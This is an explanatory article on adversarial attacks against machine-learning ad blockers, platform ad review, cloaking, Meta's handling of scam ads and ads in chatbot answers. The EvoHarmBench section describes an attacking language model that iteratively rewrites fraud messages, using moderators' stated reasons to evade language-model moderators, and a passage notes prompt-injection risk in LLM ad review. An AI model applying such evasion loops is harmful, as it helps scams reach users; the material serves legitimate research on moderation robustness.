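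Four students compared 100 of the altered pages with the originals and found minor problems on eight and no serious ones. The attack succeeded 73% of the time when the attacker had only a third of the training data. However, it took almost 15 minutes of computing per ad, and the advertiser's server had to translate the altered addresses back into ones it could process.

Some of the changes were also absurdly large. When Shin and colleagues ran A4 on a page from people.com, it added 547 invisible paragraphs and put 128,849 "#" characters into one web address. Readers wouldn't see these changes, but a blocker could easily check for them.

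### Looking for what trackers do

A tracker can easily rename its files, but it still needs to recognise visitors later. To do so, it usually stores an identifier in the browser, and it may share that identifier with other companies. *WebGraph* (2021), by Siby, Iqbal and colleagues, describes a blocker that detects these actions and relies much less on the wording of addresses. It was nearly as accurate as AdGraph and, according to the paper's abstract, cut an attacker's success rate from almost 100% to about 8%.

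This is a large improvement, but much of it follows from the design, since rewording an address does little to a classifier that ignores the wording. Siby and colleagues therefore also tried an attack that altered the graph. The 2022 version of *WebGraph* reports that this attack had limited success and sometimes backfired, causing the blocker to remove the attacker's other ads or harmless parts of the page.

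Storing and sharing identifiers is also a better sign of tracking than of advertising. A shop can advertise beside gardening articles without knowing who is reading them. If advertisers responded to WebGraph by showing more ads of this kind, WebGraph would catch fewer ads, but people who use a blocker mainly for privacy might be happy with the result.

### One change for thousands of ads

A4 works on one ad at a time, which is too slow for a company that places millions. Shin and colleagues looked for a single set of changes that would hide almost any ad, and called their attack YOPO ("You Only Perturb Once"). Tramèr and colleagues had taken a similar approach to screenshots, using a transparent pattern.

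They tried it on four blockers: AdGraph, WebGraph, PageGraph and AdFlush. PageGraph is the classifier that Sjösten and colleagues had used to write filter rules, tested here without its image analysis. AdFlush is a smaller blocker that runs as a Chrome extension. In *AdFlush*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) compared 883 possible features and kept 27, including several that describe the code inside a script. They reported an F1 of 0.98 on 10,000 websites.

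YOPO needs less information than A4. The attacker doesn't have the blocker's training data and sees only its verdicts. Shin and colleagues collected verdicts on 100,000 requests and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then searched for the set of changes δ that minimises this total:

−λ × (average error of the imitation on altered ads) + sum of (each change × its price)

No numerical feature may change by more than ε, a limit set between 5 and 40. The first part of the objective rewards changes that make the imitation classifier label ads as harmless requests. The second part penalizes changes that might break the page or attract attention, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty is 0.1 for an extra invisible element, 0.2 for an extra character in the address, 1 for adding a semicolon to the address, and 3 for removing words such as "banner".

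In the example above, YOPO might change the address to this:

`assets.adnetwork.com/js/ad_30x25.js#ver3.15;`

The address is now nine characters longer and contains a semicolon, so the cost of the change is 9 × 0.2 + 1, or 2.8. Browsers don't send anything after a "#" to the server, so the ad network receives the same request as before. YOPO copies such additions from other addresses on the page and copies its invisible elements from the page's own code, so both are harder to spot than A4's 547 paragraphs.

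YOPO took 32 seconds to find the changes. Of the ads each blocker had caught before the attack, the changes hid 57% to 62% from AdFlush, 67% to 72% from WebGraph, 71% to 86% from PageGraph and 78% to 92% from AdGraph, depending on ε and the prices. Like A4, YOPO handles only requests already in the page when the page arrives. It disrupted 14 of 400 pages.

Shin and colleagues' result for WebGraph comes from a version that used content features, including words in the address. Without those features, YOPO succeeded at most 28% of the time. The researchers considered the version without them less practical because it was less accurate, but it is closer to the idea behind WebGraph, so 28% is the fairer figure to compare with the original 8%.

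A single set of changes works on so many ads for much the same reason that good words worked on spam filters. YOPO gives every ad the same combination of yes/no features. Shin and colleagues found that 98% of the requests with this combination in AdGraph's data were harmless, so the classifier had learned to treat it as strong evidence that a request was safe, even though an ad can have the same features.

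They also tested two defences. One was adversarial training, which adds altered ads to the training data with the correct label. The other made the classifier ignore the yes/no features that had helped the attack most, and adjusted the training data so that low counts indicated a harmless request. To lower a count, an attacker would have to delete parts of the page. The table shows how often YOPO succeeded with ε set to 10.

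| Blocker | No defence | Adversarial training | Changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 89% | 81% | 40% |
| PageGraph | 84% | 75% | 65% |
| WebGraph | 71% | 64% | 49% |
| AdFlush | 62% | 54% | 43% |

Adversarial training helped little and reduced AdGraph's recall by 15 percentage points. Changing the features worked better and barely affected accuracy, but at least four in ten ads still evaded detection, and an attack designed to defeat this defence might let even more through.

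### AdVersa and features without a simple meaning

An attacker can add a semicolon to a web address, so in *AdVersa*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted features that would be harder to control. Four of the five researchers had also worked on AdFlush. Their new blocker relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from text or code. Similar inputs get similar numbers. Each number depends on the whole input and usually has no simple meaning.

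AdVersa runs on the user's computer. A browser extension sends each request to a program that computes the features and cancels the request if it seems to be for an ad or tracker. Of the classifier's 205 features, 113 come from an embedding of the requested address, 74 from an embedding of the domain name that the request came from, and 8 from an embedding of the code. The other ten are older kinds of features, such as whether the address contains advertising words.

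To build their dataset, Lim and colleagues visited the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites once a month from April to August and recorded 2.74 million requests. They labeled the requests using five filter lists. They trained AdVersa and three older blockers on requests from the first three months and measured F1 in three ways.

| Blocker | Requests held out from training | Sites held out from training | August requests, no retraining |
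|---|---|---|---|
| AdVersa | 98.23% | 91.47% | 98.10% |
| AdFlush | 94.62% | 90.36% | 92.93% |
| AdGraph | 90.77% | 81.80% | 84.22% |
| WebGraph | 86.13% | 72.79% | 75.58% |

The 98.23% is probably too high. Lim and colleagues write that no site appears in both the training data and this test, but that is inconsistent with their own counts. The training data cover 8,057 sites and the test covers 7,179, but only about 8,160 sites were available in total, so at least 7,000 must be in both. A classifier can do well on a site it was trained on by remembering which companies advertise there.

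The test on 1,000 separate sites is a better guide to how AdVersa would perform on a page it hasn't seen. Its recall there was 89%, so it missed about one ad or tracker in nine, compared with one in 57 on the held-out requests. Its lead over AdFlush also shrank from 3.6 points to 1.1. Removing the features based on the source domain raised AdVersa's F1 on the new sites to 92.32%, because those features had helped it memorise sites rather than recognise ads.

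AdVersa's performance barely declined over two months, while the older blockers' error rates rose by 23–69%. This is encouraging, but the August test again used sites from the same group as the training data. The August crawl crashed partway through and covered fewer than half as many sites as July's. A fairer test would have combined new sites with a longer delay.

AdVersa is also fast enough to use, though pages loaded more slowly with it than with Adblock Plus, which uses filter lists. The median page took 3.55 seconds to load with AdVersa, 2.71 seconds with Adblock Plus and 3.64 seconds without a blocker.

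### Is AdVersa twice as robust?

Lim and colleagues say their design is twice as robust against attacks as the best earlier blockers. They attacked each blocker with YOPO, using four values of ε and three sets of prices. The table gives the attack's highest success rate at each ε across all three sets.

| Limit on each change (ε) | AdFlush | AdVersa, no embeddings attacked | AdVersa, address embeddings attacked |
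|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.75% | 9.41% | 18.04% |
| 10 | 28.39% | 17.68% | 19.55% |
| 20 | 27.06% | 18.88% | 19.93% |
| 40 | 32.21% | 23.64% | 24.66% |

AdVersa does better than AdFlush in every row, but it is twice as robust only when ε is 5. When ε is 40, the attack still succeeds about three-quarters as often against AdVersa as against AdFlush.

The main test also leaves out most of the possible attacks on AdVersa, because it assumes that the attacker can't change any embedding, and embeddings supply 195 of the 205 features. In the other test, the attacker can change the address embeddings, and AdVersa is never twice as robust as AdFlush, even when ε is 5. The attacker can't change the code embeddings in either test.

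Lim and colleagues defend this assumption with an example. They altered the embedding of a real tracking script and tried to turn the result back into code. The new script was gibberish, and after they repaired it by hand, AdVersa detected it again. This shows that writing working code with a particular embedding is hard, but an attacker can use any embedding that AdVersa accepts. Adding unused text to an address or harmless lines to a script changes its embedding, and someone with a copy of the blocker could try thousands of additions and keep whichever worked. Lim and colleagues assume that attackers can make unlimited queries, but they didn't test this simpler method.

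The YOPO attack also seems to have been far from the best possible. With the default prices and the embeddings protected, its success rate against AdVersa was 9.41% at an ε of 5, 1.14% at 10, 2.37% at 20 and 12.53% at 40. An ideal attack would never do worse at a higher ε, because a higher ε allows every change that a lower one does. The worst-case success rate is therefore probably higher than the rates in the table.

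The damage is greater than the reported figures suggest. Shin and colleagues counted the share of previously caught ads that escaped, while Lim and colleagues use the error rate on the attacked test data, which seems to include harmless requests. AdVersa's accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 34% of the test requests were for ads or trackers. AdFlush's error rate of 32.21% is therefore close to what a blocker would get if it missed every ad and tracker but made no other mistakes.

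The recall figures support the same conclusion. With the embeddings protected, the attack lowered recall in the worst cases by 67 percentage points for AdVersa and 89 for AdFlush, so AdVersa would catch about 31% of ads and trackers and AdFlush about 5%. AdVersa is clearly more robust, but hiding more than two-thirds of its ads would probably still be enough for an advertiser.

The difference in counting may also explain a dispute between the two teams. Shin and colleagues fooled AdFlush up to 62% of the time, while Lim and colleagues fooled it 32% of the time. Lim and colleagues blame errors in the copies of older blockers that Shin's team built. The copy of WebGraph used content features that they say the original lacked. The copy of AdFlush used a random forest, whereas the original used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier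 ones.

They have a good case on WebGraph, since YOPO did much worse once Shin and colleagues removed the content features. Their case on AdFlush is weaker, because Shin and colleagues also tried AdFlush's features with two kinds of gradient boosting, and YOPO still succeeded 59% to 63% of the time.

### Learning from the lists it is meant to replace

All these accuracy figures depend on filter lists. Labelling hundreds of thousands of requests by hand would take too long, so researchers label a request as an ad if a list would block it. A perfect score then means only that the classifier makes the same decisions as the lists, including their mistakes.

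If an advertiser moves a file to an address that no rule covers, the lists let the ad through and the training data record it as harmless. A classifier trained on these data may learn to let similar ads through too. If it blocks the ad anyway, the test counts that correct decision as an error. The scores are therefore least reliable for ads that have just escaped the lists, which are the ads a classifier would be most useful for catching.

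Iqbal and colleagues acknowledged the problem and checked some of the disagreements by hand. Of the 282 images that AdGraph flagged and the lists allowed, AdGraph was right about 132 and wrong about 129, and the researchers couldn't decide on the other 21. Of 300 images that the lists blocked and AdGraph allowed, the lists were right about 180 and AdGraph about 83. AdGraph did worse on scripts. Of 100 scripts that it flagged and the lists allowed, only 11 were clearly for ads or tracking, and another 22 had both advertising and ordinary functions.

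The researchers concluded that AdGraph's real accuracy was higher than 95.33%, because in some of the cases counted as its errors, AdGraph was right and the filter lists were wrong. But they checked only the cases where the two disagreed. A classifier trained on the lists can miss the same ads the lists miss, and this check would not have found those errors.

A classifier also needs new labels as the web changes, and if they come from filter lists, volunteers still have to produce them. Lim and colleagues tried to reduce this work. They sorted July's requests into 157 groups of similar ones and picked the most typical requests in each group. They checked these against existing filter rules and examined by hand only those that no rule matched. They then gave each whole group the label that most of its typical requests had received.

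With the smallest sample, the researchers had to examine only 20 requests. They estimate that volunteers had examined at least 12,346 to update the filter lists. AdVersa's F1 in August was 98.42% after retraining on the researchers' labels, 98.78% after retraining on labels from the updated lists, and 98.10% without retraining.

The saving is less impressive than it sounds because AdVersa had hardly declined. AdFlush got slightly worse after the same treatment. The researchers also left out the two largest groups, which had more than 30,000 requests each. The figure of 20 is puzzling because the smallest sample was 10% of each group, July's data contained almost 600,000 requests, and most web requests are harmless, so the method as described should have left far more to check. The method also still starts from rules that volunteers wrote.

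A more independent test would use a few thousand requests that people had labelled without consulting the lists, preferably including ads that the lists had missed. Iqbal and colleagues suggested collecting corrections from users instead. That could work if enough people used the blocker, although advertisers could submit false corrections.

Classifiers can also help the volunteers rather than replace them. Iqbal and colleagues proposed using AdGraph to find mistakes and outdated rules in filter lists, and to write rules for languages with few volunteers, as Sjösten and colleagues later did. This also avoids the need to build AdGraph into users' browsers, where it works best. When its makers tried to build it as an ordinary extension, recall fell by 16%. AdGuard's *Beyond Filter Lists* gives deep browser integration and constant maintenance as AdGraph's main drawbacks. AdGuard makes a blocker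 that depends on hand-written rules, so it has an interest in defending them, but it is right that they remain the standard method. Its *Google’s Gemini blocked billions of bad ads* notes that AI has not replaced them so far, and that they have become so complex that writing them resembles programming.

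## Fraudulent ads and the platforms' automatic ad review

Google and Facebook review ads with their own filters and earn money from the ads they show. Most advertisers are honest, but the rest include sellers of counterfeit goods, fake investment advisers and people spreading malware. The dishonest ones pay far more than spammers to reach people, so they need enough victims to cover the cost of their ads.

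### From submission to takedown

An advertiser opens an account and submits an ad's text and images, along with the address of its landing page, which opens when someone clicks the ad. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google then checked the ad. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, fetched the landing page, and then a large set of models scored the ad. The models used the wording of the ad and the page, including odd spellings meant to get past a word filter. They also used the page's images and layout, any redirects to other sites, and information about the advertiser's account.

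The most effective models were linear classifiers, which add up weights as the early spam filters did. Ordinary training worked poorly because bad ads were so rare. Google's engineers instead trained a model on pairs of ads, one bad and one good, and adjusted the weights so that the bad ad scored higher. This raised recall by as much as 15% at the strict threshold for automatic blocking. For the hardest categories, a first model cleared the obviously fine ads, then specialised models each checked the rest for one type of violation.

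The engineers also converted each model's raw scores into probabilities, so about 90% of the ads that score 0.9 should turn out to be bad. A threshold of 0.9 then means the same thing after someone retrains the model.

When the models were confident, the system blocked or approved the ad automatically. Trained reviewers checked some of the ads the models were unsure about. Google had tried cheaper crowd workers, but their labels weren't good enough. To choose among ads with similar scores, the system divided the number of times each ad had appeared by a random number between 0 and 1, and picked the ads with the highest results. Widely seen ads were usually picked first, but any ad could be picked, so Google could use the same reviews to estimate how much the system was missing. This method increased the reviewers' effective impact by 50%.

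Approval wasn't final, because a landing page can change after the review. Reviewers also sampled ads that were already running. Experts searched for new kinds of scam and wrote rules to catch them. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact but, like a new entry on a filter list, they could stop a new scheme within minutes.

Sculley and colleagues thought that human review would also make the system harder to reverse-engineer with test ads, the way Lowd and Meek had reverse-engineered spam filters. That seems plausible, but outsiders can't tell how well the system worked because Google rescaled the precision and recall in the published graphs to hide the real values.

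### Language models as reviewers

Those models needed labelled examples of every kind of violation. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs far fewer. People and a language model write descriptions of what a policy forbids, and a neural network turns these descriptions and the images from new ads into embeddings. An image probably breaks the policy if its embedding is close to that of a description. When the policy changes, Google can write new descriptions instead of collecting and labelling thousands of images.

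A language model can also judge an ad directly. Google's engineers tried this for sexual content in image ads, but *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) called running such models on every image ad impractical because of the computing power required. Text takes less computing power to process, and by the end of 2025 Google reviewed most Responsive Search Ads, a common type of text ad, as soon as advertisers submitted them, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Google's Gemini models also use the account's age and patterns across campaigns, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*.

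Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts more than 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the ads Google caught. Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* presents it as a share of all ads that broke the rules, which would mean almost perfect recall. If Google had missed another 2 billion bad ads, the published figure would still be 99%, although Google would have stopped only about 80% of the bad ads in time.

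Google also suspended fewer advertiser accounts, down from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land. Google attributes the drop to greater precision, and EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that wrongful suspensions fell by 80%. Google's explanation may well be right, since a model that analyzes ads more accurately can reject one ad without closing the whole account. But suspensions would also fall if more scammers went undetected, and these totals can't rule that out.

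### Rewriting a message until it passes

Scammers can use language models too. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models detect harmful messages that are repeatedly rewritten. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, started with 5,002 real Chinese-language messages that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The messages included fraud, gambling, spam and ads that direct people to contacts outside the platform.

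They sorted the messages into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. For each group, an attacking language model devised a rewriting strategy, such as replacing words with others that sound the same, and applied it to every message. The moderator under test then accepted or blocked each new version and gave a reason. The attacking model used those reasons to revise its strategy and kept the revision only if it improved the group's overall score. This continued for 12 rounds.

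The attacking model also compared each rewrite with the original and scored, from 0 to 1, how well a reader could still recognise the harmful meaning. A rewrite counted as successful only if it got past the moderator and scored at least 0.5.

| Moderator | Original messages missed | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
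| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

On average, the moderators caught about 62% of the original messages but at most 20% of the rewrites. Most of this drop came in the early rounds. The attack succeeded 90% of the time for gambling and fraud, compared with 63% for abuse.

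People tested the readability score by examining 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. They found that the harmful meaning survived in 228 (84%) of the 272 rewrites that the model had scored as readable, but also in 128 of the 166 that it had scored as unreadable. Jian and colleagues therefore consider their success rates conservative. Even if 16% of the counted successes were wrong and the model had missed no others, the average success rate would still be about 67%.

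The 38% miss rate for the original messages probably overstates the rate for ordinary harmful content, since all of these messages had already escaped one filter. The test also contains no harmless messages, so a moderator could score well by blocking almost everything. The results depend heavily on the attacking model. The main attacker, an older DeepSeek model, succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-32B and 12% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was low mostly because it refused to help or wrote harmless versions, but a scammer would choose a model that cooperates.

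A real ad platform also reveals less than these moderators did, and it may close the account of an advertiser whose ads keep failing review. But a scammer could test an ad privately on another model and submit only the finished version, since rewrites developed against one commercial model still succeeded 49% to 55% of the time against a different one.

Using a language model to review ads also creates a risk of prompt injection, because the advertiser writes the text that the model reads. A platform that lets the model approve ads on its own is more exposed than one that also checks the account and landing page separately.

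### A different page for the reviewer

Scammers can get past ad review without rewriting their landing page by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to the platform's crawler and the scam to customers. The website chooses which page to show based on clues about who is visiting, such as the visitor's network and browser.

For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, obtained ten cloaking programs from underground sellers at prices from $167 to $13,188. Scammers used their own filter lists of internet addresses to keep reviewers out. One service charged $350 a year for a list of 54,166 addresses used mainly by search engines' crawlers, and updated it twice a day. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of security companies and entire universities.

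To detect cloaking, the researchers visited each page as 11 kinds of visitor. One was a simple crawler on Google's own network, while others imitated people using phones or home computers. Honest pages can also vary between visits, for instance when a shop shows local prices or a simpler layout on a phone. A classifier therefore compared the pages' text, topics, images, structure and redirects to find differences that had no such innocent explanation. It classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled addresses correctly, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

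The researchers then ran the detector on search results and ads for products that often attract scammers, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. It flagged 4.9% of the ads and 11.7% of the top 100 search results for hiding something from Google's crawler. If the false-positive rate stayed at 0.9%, about 18% of the flagged ads were honest. False positives would be a much bigger problem among ads in general. If only one ad in 1,000 used cloaking, the detector would flag about nine honest ads for each cloaked one.

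Scammers can also learn to recognise a crawler's new disguises. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested comparing the pages that real users receive, and *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) describes a system that works on the user's side. Checking what users receive is a stronger defence, because a scammer who shows real customers a harmless page can't defraud them. But it requires people to share information about the pages they visit, which many would reasonably refuse.

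In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the ads that readers see after ad networks have done their checks. They collected 186,000 ad addresses from news sites over five months and found more than 10,000 cases in which an ad led to a "problematic advertorial", a promotional page made to look like a news article. The ads appeared on 193 news sites, including CNN and The Guardian. About 44% of the advertorials dealt with sensitive topics such as health products, and many hid their disclosures in small or faint print.

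The researchers counted a page only if its structure resembled an advertorial and outside security services gave reasons to distrust its domain. Meeting these criteria doesn't prove fraud, and the study didn't measure cloaking. But an automated visitor posing as a reader could find these pages, so cloaking can't be the only reason dubious ads get through.

### What Meta's staff estimated

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025. Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These ads earned it about $7 billion a year. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the investigation and its follow-up stories.

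Meta's systems had already flagged many of the advertisers. But the company banned an advertiser automatically only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged likely scammers more to win its ad auctions. Some would give up, and the rest would pay Meta more for each ad. Staff called these "penalty bids" a centrepiece of their effort to reduce scams.

Meta didn't block small advertisers until it had flagged them for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could accumulate more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

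Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to provide a corrected figure. He defended the penalty bids, saying they had reduced scam reports and slightly lowered Meta's total ad revenue. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

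The $7 billion estimate is more useful for judging fraud than the $16 billion one, which also includes things like illegal gambling. The smaller figure is still about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. The drop in user reports is encouraging, but it could also mean that people stopped reporting scams because Meta didn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

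### Choosing the threshold

A classifier can estimate the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, but someone still has to decide how high it must be for a ban. Let p be that probability, S the cost of leaving a scammer active and B the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A ban is worthwhile if

p × S > (1 − p) × B

which is true when p is greater than B / (B + S). A 95% threshold therefore makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer active. Someone who considers it only four times as bad would choose 80%. Meta may never have made this calculation, and penalty bids gave it a third option, but its threshold put a great deal of weight on avoiding wrongful bans.

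Suppose a platform has 1,000 suspicious advertisers and its scores are accurate:

| Probability of fraud | Advertisers | Scammers | Honest advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 85% | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 320 |

Every advertiser spends $1,000 a month, and every scammer takes $5,000 a month from users. The platform can choose among three thresholds:

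| Threshold | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Monthly ad revenue lost | Monthly user losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 3 | $100,000 | $485,000 |
| 80% | 267 | 33 | $300,000 | $1,335,000 |
| 50% | 447 | 153 | $600,000 | $2,235,000 |

At a 95% threshold, the platform leaves 430 of the 527 scammers active. Lowering the threshold to 80% would save users another $850,000 a month, but it would cost the platform $200,000 and wrongly ban 30 more businesses. The classifier is equally good in all three cases. If the platform doesn't have to compensate victims, it has a financial reason to prefer the highest threshold.

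According to a February 2025 document seen by Reuters, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. The limit covered lost revenue from scammers as well as from honest advertisers banned by mistake. In the example, a limit of $150,000 would rule out the 80% threshold, even though 89% of the advertisers banned at that threshold are scammers.

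Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this. The company planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be difficult under a hard limit unless other advertisers bought most of the freed ad space. But a manager also told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," so the figure evidently influenced their work.

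Meta expected fines to be small compared with its revenue from scam ads. It anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months.

Meta's researchers faced a similar choice when they built a system to find hijacked business accounts, which scammers can use to run ads under an honest company's name. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how they first had an AI agent investigate each account and decide whether someone had taken it over. The agent found 92% of the hijacked accounts (its recall), but only 25% of the accounts it flagged had been hijacked (its precision). They then had the agent only investigate, and a separate program made the decision using learned rules and statistics. Precision rose to 44.6%, but recall fell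 to 66%.

For every 100 hijacked accounts, the agent alone would find 92 and wrongly flag 276 honest ones. The new system would find 66 and wrongly flag 82. The new system scores higher on the researchers' overall measure of accuracy, but the better choice depends on what Meta does with flagged accounts. If Meta only asks the owner to confirm a login, 276 false alarms may be acceptable. They would do much more harm if Meta suspended each business's ads.

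### Who is behind the account

Banning a scammer achieves little if the same person can return under another name. Reuters found that a person could buy most ads on Meta with only an account, which required an email address or phone number and an unverified name and birthdate. Google began checking the identity of all its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

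Meta estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. According to the documents, the company decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta was trying to stall regulation. He called verification useful but "not a silver bullet", and said that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

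Taiwan made advertiser verification compulsory and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company complied. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. The government had also built its own system for scanning ads and a website for reporting them, so the declines can't all be credited to verification. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. But its software then showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved there.

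Scammers can also forge an identity or rent someone else's account. Consultants hired by Meta found that fraudulent advertisers in China used stolen accounts and AI-generated documents. Meta sold most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies and gave them extra protection against false alarms. When its software flagged an agency's ad, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days. Staff noted that by then, a scam had often reached enough people to succeed.

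Horwitz tested this arrangement. He told several intermediaries that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and they sold him access to protected accounts for $30 or less each. His ads promised a weekly return of 10%. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variations and began approving the ads within 20 minutes. More than 20,000 people saw them over a week. Horwitz told those who replied that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

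In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta reduced banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. Still, the episode is strong evidence that Meta needed more than better technology to reduce fraud.

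### Regulators and lawsuits

Outsiders can check some of Meta's work in its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff learned that Japanese regulators were searching it for scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram, so it protected some users. But the searches were no longer a fair test of Meta's work, because staff had cleaned up the results for those words. Meta later used the method in other countries.

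Several lawsuits followed the Reuters reports. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California did so in May 2026. In September, three people who said they had lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued over the ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case.

In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office accuses Meta of knowingly profiting from fraud while assuring the public that it was fighting the problem. It also alleges that Meta's tools helped scammers design their ads and find vulnerable people. That allegation could matter because US law generally protects platforms from liability for content that others create.

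*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded". The company said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year and expanded advertiser verification. Rhode Island is seeking penalties, compensation for consumers and a court order requiring Meta to address scam ads. If courts make Meta pay for victims' losses, it will have a financial reason to ban advertisers when it is less certain that they are scammers.

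## Ads written into chatbot answers

Facebook and Google know which of their content is advertising because someone paid them to show it, but a person reading a chatbot's answer may have no way to tell. An ad can sit in a labelled box beside the answer or be part of the sentences the chatbot writes. Blockers can hide the box with the same kind of rule they use on other sites, but they would have to recognise an ad within a sentence from its wording before they could remove it.

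### Labelled ads below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By late October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, but not on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

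The standard ad is a labelled box below the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit below ChatGPT's tips for planning a potluck. OpenAI widened the standard box at the end of October, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready.

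OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers can't alter or rank what the model writes, and by default the model can't see the ad. The ad system does use the conversation, though, as well as the ad's text, the advertiser's bid and, if the user allows it, past chats. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that this system has its own language model, which works out what the user wants and runs the auction.

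Outsiders have little evidence for checking OpenAI's statement. When eyeo tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, the answers sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertised brand, according to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI*. That fits OpenAI's statement, but eyeo ran only a few sessions, and detecting a slight preference for advertisers would take many more.

Copilot's ads, like ChatGPT's, appear below the answer with a label, but Copilot first writes a sentence connecting the user's question to the sponsored product, so the assistant writes part of the ad. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI describes going further in one test, where people who click on certain ads can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Everything the agent writes could be promotional, though the user has chosen to talk to it.

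### Hiding the box

The box is a separate element of the page, so volunteers can write a rule that hides it. Adblock Plus reports that its filters caught ChatGPT's ads from the first day. By the company's count, Adblock Plus and its sister product AdBlock blocked about 25 million of these ads between April 30 and August 17, 2026.

The counter adds one whenever a public filter rule identifies an ad on ChatGPT's site. Cornelius (2026) reported in *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million* that it had reached 16 million by July 9, or about 1.6 million a week. In the week to August 17, it rose by almost 2.8 million, probably because OpenAI launched ads in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Japan and two other countries on August 11.

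These figures show that the rules work, but not what share of ads they catch, because ads that no rule recognises aren't counted. For this reason, Adblock Plus' *AI Block-O-Meter* calls the total a minimum. It adds that filter rules can't fully capture ads inside the answer's text.

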